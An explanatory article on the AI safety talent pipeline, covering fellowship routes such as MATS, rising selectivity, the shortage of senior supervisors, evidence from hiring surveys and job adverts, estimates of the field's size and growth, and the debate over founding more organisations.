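# The AI safety talent pipeline: many junior fellows, few posts and a shortage of senior people

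## How fellowships became the way into AI safety work

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The field is small, and philanthropists fund much of it. Most newcomers enter through a fellowship, a funded programme, usually of about three months, in which they do a research project under a mentor. Since about 2023, people in the field have complained that fellowships produce more junior researchers than the field can employ, while organisations with vacancies say they cannot find the people they want. "Junior" here means someone who can do research or other work but needs regular supervision. A senior person can choose and run projects alone and supervise others, whatever their age or title.

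### From an introductory course to a post

Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for newcomers, describe the usual route into AI safety work in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026). It starts with BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses, followed by ARENA, a training camp in machine learning engineering, and then SPAR, which puts beginners on a research project with a mentor. MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, comes next, followed by a post as a junior researcher. People skip steps, and many apply to several programmes at once.

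Newcomers to AI safety are often already advanced in another subject. MATS (2026) wants applicants to know about as much of the field as a BlueDot course teaches, and its ideal applicant has done research before, "generally at a postgraduate level". Someone described as a junior researcher in debates about the talent pipeline may well have a doctorate.

Few fellows go straight from the programme into a job. Some stay on in a funded extension, some do independent research (research without an employer) on a grant, and some go home and apply for jobs. The time between the end of a fellowship and a stable post is the post-fellowship gap.

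### Twelve weeks at MATS

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, traces MATS in *AI safety fieldbuilding* to a part-time project of Stanford students. By August 2026 MATS (2026) had supported over 630 researchers. (Older posts use its early name, SERI MATS.)

MATS does the first sorting of applicants, and mentors make the final choice. Before summer 2026, each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants from the start. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the full count for the summer 2026 cohort, which paired about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum, leaving 1,991 of 2,203 applicants. A language model then graded the rest against written criteria. In the empirical track, by far the largest, research skill made up 50% of the grade, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. After this grading, 804 people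 applied to individual mentors, who ranked 189 of them, and MATS offered places to 126. For winter 2027, empirical applicants also take standardised tests, which can include a coding assessment of three to five hours, and MATS matches people to mentors using rankings from both sides.

The work is full time. A fellow spends the early weeks settling on a project with the mentor, hands in a research plan about midway and presents the results at a symposium at the end. Fellows' freedom to choose a project depends on the mentor, and some mentors fix the direction in advance. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors from the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try them before stating a preference. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps when a project stalls and can advise on publication and job applications.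 The winter 2027 stipend is $19,200, and MATS also pays for housing, travel, weekday meals and computing.

MATS fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, according to the program's *Frequently asked questions*. A mentor therefore spends at least about twelve hours supervising each fellow, and many spend more. An employer who hires someone junior must provide similar supervision every week for as long as the person needs it, which is one reason a field can run many fellowships and still create few junior posts.

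After the twelve-week main programme, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with continued stipend, computing and mentorship. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers judge their work from the main programme without knowing their names. About 75% of fellows go on to the extension. MATS expects them to work with high autonomy by then, so the extension gives junior researchers practice at working without close guidance. It also delays the job search. Someone who finished the main programme in August 2025 might not have needed a post until the following summer or later, so the number of graduates in one year is a poor guide to how many people look for work that year. In August 2026 MATS announced a further stage, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with longer projects.

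### How many people take this route

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to comments by its co-director Ryan Kidd on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). About 7% of those who completed every stage of the 2025 application got in. The summer 2026 offers come to 5.7% of applicants, so the rate has stopped falling, at least for that cohort. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but 27% of them for winter 2026. Many people are evidently willing to supervise a fellow for a few months, although MATS thinks most of them are less suitable than those it picks.

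People disagree about whether tougher selection has produced better fellows. A commenter told Kidd that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of them could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect and wrote that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen, though MATS now places mostly "Iterators", its word for people who run experiments within an existing research programme. The two were partly measuring different things, since the commenter cared about strategic judgement and said he put little weight on extra machine learning skill.

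The usual figure for the whole field is 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a spring review of about three years of posts about hiring, gives it as the expected output of technical research fellowships. Kairos and Constellation had published the same range a little earlier, describing it in a footnote as a projection from public and private information, with actual data only up to late 2024. Their list of about 20 programmes includes some for policy research, such as those of GovAI and IAPS, so "technical" is too narrow a label.

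The figure also doesn't count distinct people. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 participants in one round this year, and SPAR usually comes before MATS. Someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn probably counts twice.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and it adds that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of a shortage of places, since it falls whenever more people apply. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos thinks many of the additional ones were of lower quality. All these numbers are estimates or internal counts by people in the field, several of whom run the programmes.

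The supply of fellowships is still growing. MATS (2026) has moved from two cohorts a year to three. Kairos raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. AI companies also have their own fellowships, including one at OpenAI that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

### Hobbhahn on both sides of the table

In late summer 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, applied for full-time posts in AI safety. He had read that the field needed many more researchers and assumed he would easily find a place. He narrowed his list to five or six organisations and estimated a 5% to 20% chance of an offer from each, and about a 50% chance of at least one. He reached the final stages several times but received no offers.

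A year later he was hiring as head of Apollo Research, a new organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and had conducted some 70 to 100 interviews. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (November 2023), he wrote that there were "way more good applicants than positions". Employers in other industries expect to spend months training a new hire, but he observed that AI safety organisations could choose people who were able to contribute almost at once.

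The same post explains why fellowships became the standard way in. Hobbhahn asks the reader to imagine two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Both have a decent background in machine learning and good ideas, but one has also finished a three-month interpretability project and published the code. The employer can see what that person can do, knows that they finish things, and can put them to work sooner. The project took only three months, compared with the five or so years of education both candidates have, yet it decides who gets the job. A fellowship is a reliable way to get such a project done with help, and Hobbhahn advised job-seekers to apply for one.

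This is the experience of one applicant and one employer. Hobbhahn believed that each organisation had picked the better person, and he did not think the market had treated him unfairly. He concluded that the field needed more organisations to use the available talent, as he had already argued that September. The field was also much smaller then than it is today. 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2023 that about 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

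### Posts, senior people and skills

People who repeat the complaint often conflate three claims. The first is that the field has too few posts for the competent people who want to work in it. The second is that it has too few senior people, so an organisation with money still cannot take on juniors because nobody has time to guide them. (A field's supervision capacity is the number of juniors its senior people can guide without a loss of quality.) The third is that the programmes teach the wrong mix of skills, with too many researchers and too few people who can manage projects, run organisations or hire.

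These problems could all exist at once, but they need different remedies and would affect hiring differently. If the only problem were a lack of posts, vacancies would fill easily at every level. A shortage of senior people would leave jobs for experienced researchers and managers open for months while organisations turned good juniors away. If the mix of skills were wrong, research jobs would attract many more suitable applicants than other jobs.

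Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often draw hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements. They count about seven fellowships that train people for work other than research, with some 300 fellows in 2026. Their evidence comes from conversations with about 30 senior leaders and from hiring rounds at unnamed organisations, and they used the same post to announce a residency for the kind of people they found to be scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds shortages in both areas, with technical research lacking senior people who can mentor and manage, and operations lacking people who combine experience with knowledge of the field.

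80,000 Hours says that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Hobbhahn saw many good applicants and few posts. Both descriptions can fit the same applicants, depending on how high the employer's standards are.

### What overproduction would mean

Strictly, fellowships overproduce if, year after year, more people finish one and then want a post in the field than there are openings they could fill. Each person counts once a year, even if they finish more than one fellowship. Openings include new posts and posts that someone has left.

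Nobody publishes O. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* ends by listing missing information, including the hiring needs of policy organisations and a reliable estimate of how many people work full time in the field in 2026. G is also uncertain. The range of 2,000 to 2,500 overstates it, because some people attend two programmes in a year, go on to an extension, or return to a degree or an old job.

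The best available stand-in for O is the growth of the field, which can't be measured without estimating the field's size. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most useful source because it lists each organisation, so anyone can check the entries. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. His total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He estimated annual growth at 21% for the technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

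McAleese's total of 1,100 for 2025 is probably too low and is best read as a minimum. Readers objected that the entries for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked small, and one estimated from his past revisions that including the people he missed might raise the technical count by 50% to 100%. 80,000 Hours also credits BlueDot with nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety roles, and one course provider is unlikely to have taught almost the entire field. Kairos and Constellation refer to "a few thousand researchers" but give no method. Benjamin Todd, who made an earlier estimate of the field's size, is confident that the number working on misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

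With his figures, growth of 21% on 600 people and 30% on 500 gives roughly 275 additional posts a year for 2,000 or more fellows, or at least seven fellows for each new post. If the field is twice as large, the ratio drops to about four, and if only half of the fellows are also distinct people looking for work, it drops to about two. This estimate leaves out vacated posts, and growth in 2026 may have been faster than the trend (Kairos alone went from three staff to twelve). New posts probably fall short of the number of fellows who want one, but nobody can say by how much. A full count of openings would still need sorting by level, because most people who have just finished a fellowship could not fill a vacancy for someone who can lead a team.

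## Why organisations ask for people who need little supervision

New researchers learn from people who already do the work well, and few people in AI safety who could teach them have time. The fullest account of how this affects hiring comes from MATS Research, which runs MATS. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for that account in the last quarter of 2025.

### From scarce supervision to selective hiring

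Teichman's interviewees said that supervision capacity limits how many juniors they can take, even when there is money for more. Growing too quickly overloads existing staff, so organisations look for recruits who can set their own direction and contribute at once. If they misjudge a recruit who turns out to need help, that help takes hours from people who have none to spare.

Employers therefore want to know before hiring how well someone works alone, but a published paper does not show how much of the thinking came from the supervisor. The interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague whose standards they knew. This favours applicants who have spent months working with a well-known mentor.

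Teichman calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and fewer interviews covered governance than technical work. A few larger organisations did not fit the pattern. They clearly had the capacity to take more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

BlueDot heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. According to *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the managers struggled most to find people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared about AI risk. A good engineer, in BlueDot's description, can also help a junior colleague get unstuck on a bug. The managers did not require long experience in AI safety, since few people have it, and a few impressive projects could substitute for years of work elsewhere. BlueDot concludes that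 capable outsiders mainly lack knowledge of the field, but this should be treated with some caution because it recommends its own free course to fill that gap.

These two sets of interviews may well include some of the same organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers, but it relies on both sets and warns that much of its evidence comes from MATS, so it is not a third, independent confirmation.

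### An illustration of the limit

As a made-up example of how tight the limit could be, suppose the field has 200 seniors who supervise, each can guide three juniors, and a junior needs two years of guidance before working alone.

200 seniors × 3 juniors each ÷ 2 years = 300 junior openings a year

The field then has 600 supervised places, half of which open up each year. If funders doubled every budget, there would still be only 300 openings a year unless the money added senior people or shortened the training. If juniors needed only one year of guidance, 600 places would open up each year.

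By the same arithmetic, a senior could mentor eight fellows, one after another, in the two years it takes to train one junior employee, while spending the same number of hours a week.

The number of seniors can grow, though. If a third of the 300 people who finish their training each year went on to supervise others, the field would gain 100 seniors and could offer 150 more openings the next year. Marius Hobbhahn answers the supervision argument by saying that new organisations can grow their own mentors this way. That only works if somebody takes on the juniors, and an employer that hires only people who need no guidance adds nothing to the future supply of seniors.

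### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS had asked people in the field similar questions in the winter and spring of 2024, in 31 anonymous interviews lasting from half an hour to two hours. In its report, MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who work quickly and learn from each result. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and start new lines of work. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are strongest at managing people and projects or communicating the results. Many experienced people fit more than one type.

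In 2024 almost everyone wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to clear it. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, because the founder was usually a Connector who already had a programme to pursue and didn't need another Connector. Organisations of 10 to 30 people put Amplifiers first, because by then someone had to manage the researchers. One of the report's main contributors recalled that many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. The contributor estimated that each additional manager allows an organisation to take on five to ten more Iterators.

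MATS had begun that study partly to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. It found that this shortage mainly affected mid-sized organisations, and that even there, skill with people often mattered more than original research ideas. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team similarly called managers its most important hire and expected management capacity to limit its growth. "Senior" can therefore mean someone who knows which experiments are worth running, or someone who can manage a team well. Organisations can find the second kind outside AI safety much more easily than the first.

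In late 2025 organisations still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the routine running of experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the three types remained useful, and that AI companies now wanted Iterators with extremely good judgement about what to try. There is reason to treat the new forecast cautiously, because in 2024 few employers wanted another Connector and interviewees disagreed about future needs.

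### What AI does to junior work

Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, based on what they had seen in their own teams. Teichman heard that experienced engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than beginners do. They notice badly designed code and correct it, while juniors often accept what the tools produce and build something that others must later rewrite.

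Figures from OpenAI suggest that this could happen sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, roughly what a supervisor might give a junior to do in a day, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Success also varied by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code that serves models to users.

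OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Though hypothetical, the answer suggests that researchers already see agents as a substitute for some colleagues. Yet OpenAI has so far kept adding people to safety work. Its safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September, and the company attributes the growth partly to new hires.

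AI could also reduce the time it takes to supervise juniors. Supervisors spend much of their time helping people who are stuck, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some OpenAI teams have dropped their troubleshooting office hours because agents now provide that help. In the illustration above, if each senior could guide four juniors instead of three, the number of openings would rise from 300 to 400. It is unclear whether this outweighs the loss of routine work for juniors, and the answer may differ between a company with OpenAI's computing budget and a nonprofit with ten staff.

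### What the vacancies show

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) found that job adverts lean towards senior people, as we would expect if the interviewees are right. It counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had a senior title and 6%, about four posts, were open to beginners. The AIS Hiring Snapshot site names no author and belongs to the GitHub account bg820.

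The count uses crude rules, published in *Method & limitations* (2026). A program looks for certain words in each job title. "Manager" and "lead" count as senior, so the program would treat an office manager as a senior hire. A plain "research engineer" counts as neither senior nor junior. A post also counts as open to beginners if the advert asks for no more than two years' experience, but only 11 of the 69 adverts state a number of years. The median minimum among those 11 was four years.

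The sample is also lopsided. According to *Coverage roster* (2026), well over half of the vacancies were at two organisations, with 24 at the interpretability company Goodfire and 15 at the Center for AI Safety. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research are missing because a program could not read their job pages.

A count on a single day is also biased in a way that better keyword rules would not fix, because jobs that are hard to fill stay on the list for longer. Suppose an organisation hires one senior and one junior every six months, and the senior search takes six months while the junior search takes one month. A visitor on a random day is six times as likely to see the senior advert as the junior one. The count therefore fits the complaint that senior posts stay open, but it is poor evidence of how many juniors get jobs.

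A larger source suggests the opposite. 80,000 Hours listed an average of 105 AI-related roles a month in 2024, up from 63 the year before. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) shows that most were for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience, and that these two groups had also grown the most. Senior and entry-level posts were both less common. The sources differ partly because they use different labels, since someone with three years' experience is a junior on this job board but would not count as a beginner in the June snapshot. Both show few openings for people with no experience at all.

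Adverts also miss some of the demand for senior people. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire someone with decades of experience, but they may never advertise the post. Some ask a recruiter instead. The charity's headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, according to De Santis, who coordinated a recruitment post for the team.

### How much experience is enough

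In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they planned to hire and whom they struggled to find. Several said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could get a job after a BlueDot course or a fellowship. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) adds that this does not apply to technical research, which is what most fellowships train people for. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty.

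The people these leaders found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Senior researchers are not on the list, which is some evidence against the idea that they are the main shortage everywhere. However, the summary is a newsletter written to encourage job-seekers, and it omits how many leaders named each group.

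Outside technical research, then, the bar looks lower than the MATS interviews imply, yet many people with long careers say they do not clear it easily. In interviews in 2026, 18 professionals described their attempts to enter AI safety, and seven leaders and recruiters gave the employers' side. The professionals came from technology, government, law, communications and similar fields, and had worked for 15 years on average. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying.

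Employers had reasons to be cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that people with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. But one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready for the next stage, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional skill.

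Employers want people who combine experience with knowledge of the field and commitment to its aims. Few people have all three, though experience alone is evidently not in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the choice for senior operations posts as "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

The interviews are weaker evidence about research. Someone with 25 years in government cannot supervise experiments on neural networks, so the rejection of such people does not show that research supervisors are plentiful. Most interviewees had also responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, which probably attracted people who were having a hard time.

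*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) estimates that an experienced outsider could learn what they are missing in about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. It argues that fellowships suit beginners but ask too much of established people, who would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. It proposes that organisers instead invite people with a strong record to a short workshop, then offer them a grant and help with finding a post or a co-founder. A commenter with experience of running an AI safety group doubted that people can learn the basics so quickly, and thought some of the obstacles usefully filter for commitment. If experienced people can learn this quickly, much of the shortage outside research is a failure of recruitment. Otherwise, they need guidance too, and they compete with juniors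 for it.

### Researchers and generalists

Christopher Clay, who also collected data on where fellows end up, argues that the field trains too many researchers and too few generalists, the people who manage, communicate and run organisations. In 2025 he counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, and only three were for people who did not want to do research. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants.

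Clay worries most about how this affects selection. To get into a research fellowship, people must show that they are among the best at research. Many later move into policy or management, which may be only their second-best skill, while others who would have made excellent managers never get in. A fellowship also shows commitment, so a former fellow who became a research manager may beat an outsider with a business degree and years of management experience for a job.

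An experienced recruiter who read this said that he would also choose the former fellow, because he had taught researchers to be adequate managers but could not teach a manager enough of the technical side to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed, based on his experience of teaching mathematics to non-technical staff. Their objection applies to jobs that involve directing technical work, and applies much less to a head of operations or a press officer.

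Clay also cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of AI safety grew, who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit. The survey covered the whole movement, so its results may not apply to AI safety. Research was still the skill most often required for AI roles on the 80,000 Hours job board in 2023 and 2024. There could still be a shortage of generalists, because that depends on how many suitable people apply, and Kairos and Constellation found far fewer suitable applicants for posts outside research.

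The arguments about generalists and supervision overlap more than they conflict. A good research manager is an Amplifier, and by the 2024 estimate each one makes room for five to ten researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that research managers don't need to be great researchers. Some fellows now aiming for research posts might do more for the field by learning to manage.

### What employers want changed

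Most of the changes Teichman's interviewees suggested would help them learn more about candidates before hiring. They said three months is often too short to distinguish someone who can work independently from someone who does well under close guidance, and they wanted to observe people for longer in realistic conditions. MATS's extension already offers something close to this.

Some organisations instead wanted a four-week work trial whose only purpose is to find people to hire. They estimated it would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. Such trials suit people who are free to travel and have no other job. Several of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had family responsibilities, and one said that even a work test of a few days causes trouble with visas and time off.

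Interviewees also asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. They give little weight to academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A standard form could help fellows whose mentors the employer does not know personally. But mentors want their own fellows to find jobs, so the scores would soon be as uninformative as professors' letters unless someone checked them against how the fellows later performed.

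None of these three changes gives senior researchers more time. They would increase hiring where employers have turned away capable people out of uncertainty, but where every supervised place is full, they would mainly change who gets the places. Two other proposals aim to make fellows need less help once they start. Technical fellows would practise on large shared codebases like those AI companies use, and policy fellows would work inside congressional offices, agencies or think tanks instead of writing a policy paper alone. The policy fellows would still need a supervisor in the host office, but that person need not be one of AI safety's own senior people.

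## The case for founding more organisations, and the case against

Founding new organisations is the most direct way to create more posts. Marius Hobbhahn argued for this in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently founded Apollo Research and told readers the piece was "certainly biased".

### Hobbhahn's argument

Apollo was hiring at the time, and Hobbhahn thought its applicants alone could staff several new organisations. His best guess was that the field had 2 to 20 times as many usable applicants as places. The lower figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, and the higher one also includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentorship.

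He said he had no solid method and was going by Apollo's applications, the people he had seen other employers and training programmes reject, and conversations with people who were hiring. One person may apply to five organisations, so impressions like these can overstate the total. The range also combines people with different needs. At the high end, each place has about 2 people who could start with little help and another 18 who would need a mentor for months. Money for new organisations would be enough to employ the 2, but the 18 need mentors, whom existing employers lack.

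One reader asked why some posts paid so well if there were so many applicants. Pay is high partly because nonprofits compete with technology companies for the same engineers. High pay would also fit with a shortage of the people employers most want.

Hobbhahn then argued that existing organisations grow too slowly. In a passage he called fairly speculative, he compared the task of aligning AI with the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) and the Apollo programme (400,000). He estimated that at most 500 people worked on alignment full time, so matching those projects meant growing roughly a thousandfold. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but he wanted it every two years because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. A commenter who had asked several organisations why they did not hire more people came to think that growth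 is harder than it looks. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes can hurt the reputation of the others.

Hobbhahn thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed. Most of their staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety, and some would have gone to work on making AI more capable. Staff could also take what they had learned to an organisation that survived. He therefore wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. Elsewhere in the post he suggested $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. A group could begin by repeating and extending published work, and disband if it found nothing worth pursuing.

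The claim about cost is convincing for junior staff whom nobody else would employ, but weaker for founders. Someone who can run a research group usually has other good options, and if they leave an employer, the juniors there lose a supervisor.

### Agendas, mentors and the best researchers

Hobbhahn had heard the objection that the field lacked good research agendas and people to lead them, so more organisations would have nothing worthwhile to do. He answered that people can learn research leadership by doing it, and that he knew many people without such experience whom he would trust to run an agenda for three to ten researchers. This answer has held up partly because funders now have more project ideas than founders to run them. In late 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by the head of AI governance at Coefficient Giving, listed projects that nobody was running,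 including better reporting of AI incidents, technology to verify international AI treaties, and policy work in neglected countries. But an organisation formed to copy existing research for a year would not fill any of those gaps.

He responded to the complaint that mentors are scarce by arguing that all senior people started as juniors and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors. He also thought that capable mentors at the big AI companies had little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations increase supervision capacity if they draw in such people, but they only move it around, at least for the first few years, if their founders leave small nonprofits where they already supervise juniors.

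Some people hold that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and will find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn pointed out that nobody can reliably identify these researchers in advance, and that they get more done with a team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately, which makes this his strongest reply. He added that the same reasoning could justify stopping the field's growth at any size, whether 500 people or a million. This is a fair objection to treating the current size as special, but it does not show that the next thousand people would be worth their salaries.

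His optimism about hiring operations staff is now out of date. Before he started Apollo, he worried about finding them, but he then found plenty of good ones. By 2026, employers were describing senior operations staff as among the hardest to find, and a new organisation needs at least one.

### What the main funder could handle

Ajeya Cotra, who funded technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments that the organisation wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that founders would still not find it easy to raise money. Cotra was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, had no team yet, and was holding off on open calls because nobody had time to read the applications. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's career change or doctorate. In its experience, new organisations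 often brought complications, particularly when the founders were young. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) expected that fund to prioritise individual researchers over most new organisations as well.

Cotra's account suggests that a shortage of people to assess proposals mattered at least as much as the shortage of money Hobbhahn had suspected. The shortage of assessors has lasted even as funding has grown. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since 2025, expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Its technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, and tripled its headcount in a year. Yet in May 2026 the funder was still extending a hiring deadline because it had too few applicants. It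 said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. These sources are recruitment posts, so they may emphasise the shortage.

Coefficient Giving has also changed how it looks for new organisations. It took expressions of interest in AI governance from individuals and organisations until January 2026. By May it had closed one open call so that staff could do more of what it calls active grantmaking, in which they define a project, find a founder and persuade them to take the money. This takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. It also favours people grantmakers already know and rate highly, whereas Hobbhahn had wanted quick funding for groups with little track record.

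A commenter who has made grants for another funder named five organisations, including Apollo, that could absorb another $10 million. The post's author replied that an organisation can do good work and still fall below the funder's bar for extra money, or wait because nobody has time to reassess it. The author also said that many grantmaking posts suit new graduates, but that the team can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers; the organisations it funds face the same limit.

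Other funders have grown too. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 total, and Macroscopic planned to give $100 million this year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A founder whom Coefficient Giving turns down has more alternatives than in 2023, though Coefficient Giving probably still provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money.

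### Kidd's growth targets

Two years after Hobbhahn's post, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd put more of the blame on status. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he wrote that research roles bring more prestige, better pay and better access to offices and advisers than founding does. He also thought that the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, which makes them poorly suited to raising venture capital. He called the post a set of hot takes and declared his own interest as a founder. One of his proposals was that funders issue calls specifically for new organisations, with examples of projects they would like to see.

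Kidd put the growth in employed research talent at 1.25 times a year, close to Stephen McAleese's estimate for technical staff, and he wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The trend falls short of that:

1.25⁸ ≈ 6, while 10^(1/8) ≈ 1.33 and 100^(1/8) ≈ 1.78

The table applies these rates to McAleese's count of about 1,100 people in the whole field and assumes that nobody leaves.

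| Growth per year | Size after eight years | People added in the first year | Share of the field with under a year's experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | 6 times | 275 | 20% |
| 1.33 times | 10 times | about 370 | 25% |
| 1.78 times | 100 times | about 860 | 44% |

The lower target is close to the trend, needing about 90 more posts in the first year, or nine additional organisations with ten staff each. The upper target needs about 580 more posts, or 58 such organisations, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that founders start only in the low tens of organisations a year. Nearly half the field would also be new at any time, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of supervisors. The upper target means growing a hundredfold in eight years, the same pace as tenfold every four, which Hobbhahn had thought existing organisations might manage on their own. The field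 has grown far more slowly than that, even with new organisations included.

### Should juniors found organisations?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, wants more good founders but objected to urging junior people to start organisations. Founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with no mentor to defer to and little clear feedback when they are wrong. Nanda thought this applied even to groups working in an established line of research, and he expected most attempts to found interpretability organisations to fail. He was happy for newcomers to team up with an experienced co-founder. He also doubted that founders lack status once their organisation has some momentum.

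Hobbhahn had earlier argued that people grow into leadership, and that trying and failing is better than never trying. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly with others, though he did not think they all had to publish research first. The disagreement is partly about who is harmed by mistakes. A small group that spends six months on a weak idea mostly loses its own time, but one that hires ten juniors also uses up a year of their early training.

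Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also wanted more people to found organisations but thought Kidd's reasons were poor. He wrote that someone who only wants a bigger field could join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire many people, though he thought the results would often be bad. Kidd did not believe that a great founder would grow the field more at such a company than by starting a research organisation or training programme.

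OpenAI has since kept adding people to its safety work, which supports Habryka on the numbers for at least one company. But AI companies cannot supply everything the field needs. Coefficient Giving wants a credible public scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors, and neither would be much use if the companies ran it.

Habryka also warned that growth attracts people who learn to game selection. Kidd had suggested that programmes could cope with weaker applicants by keeping their standards high. Habryka replied that people who feel entitled to a place will work against the filters, making every signal of ability less reliable. He cited the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants, but might be naive about it. He added that elite universities have survived the problem and that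 it is far less severe in AI safety.

### The dispute over MATS entrants

Habryka's main example was MATS, and he was the commenter who told Kidd that its typical participant had got worse. Kidd replied that mentor ratings had risen, but this did not persuade Habryka, because it could mean that more mentors now want machine learning skill and little else. The falling acceptance rate did not persuade him either, since his theory predicts that more people will compete to get in.

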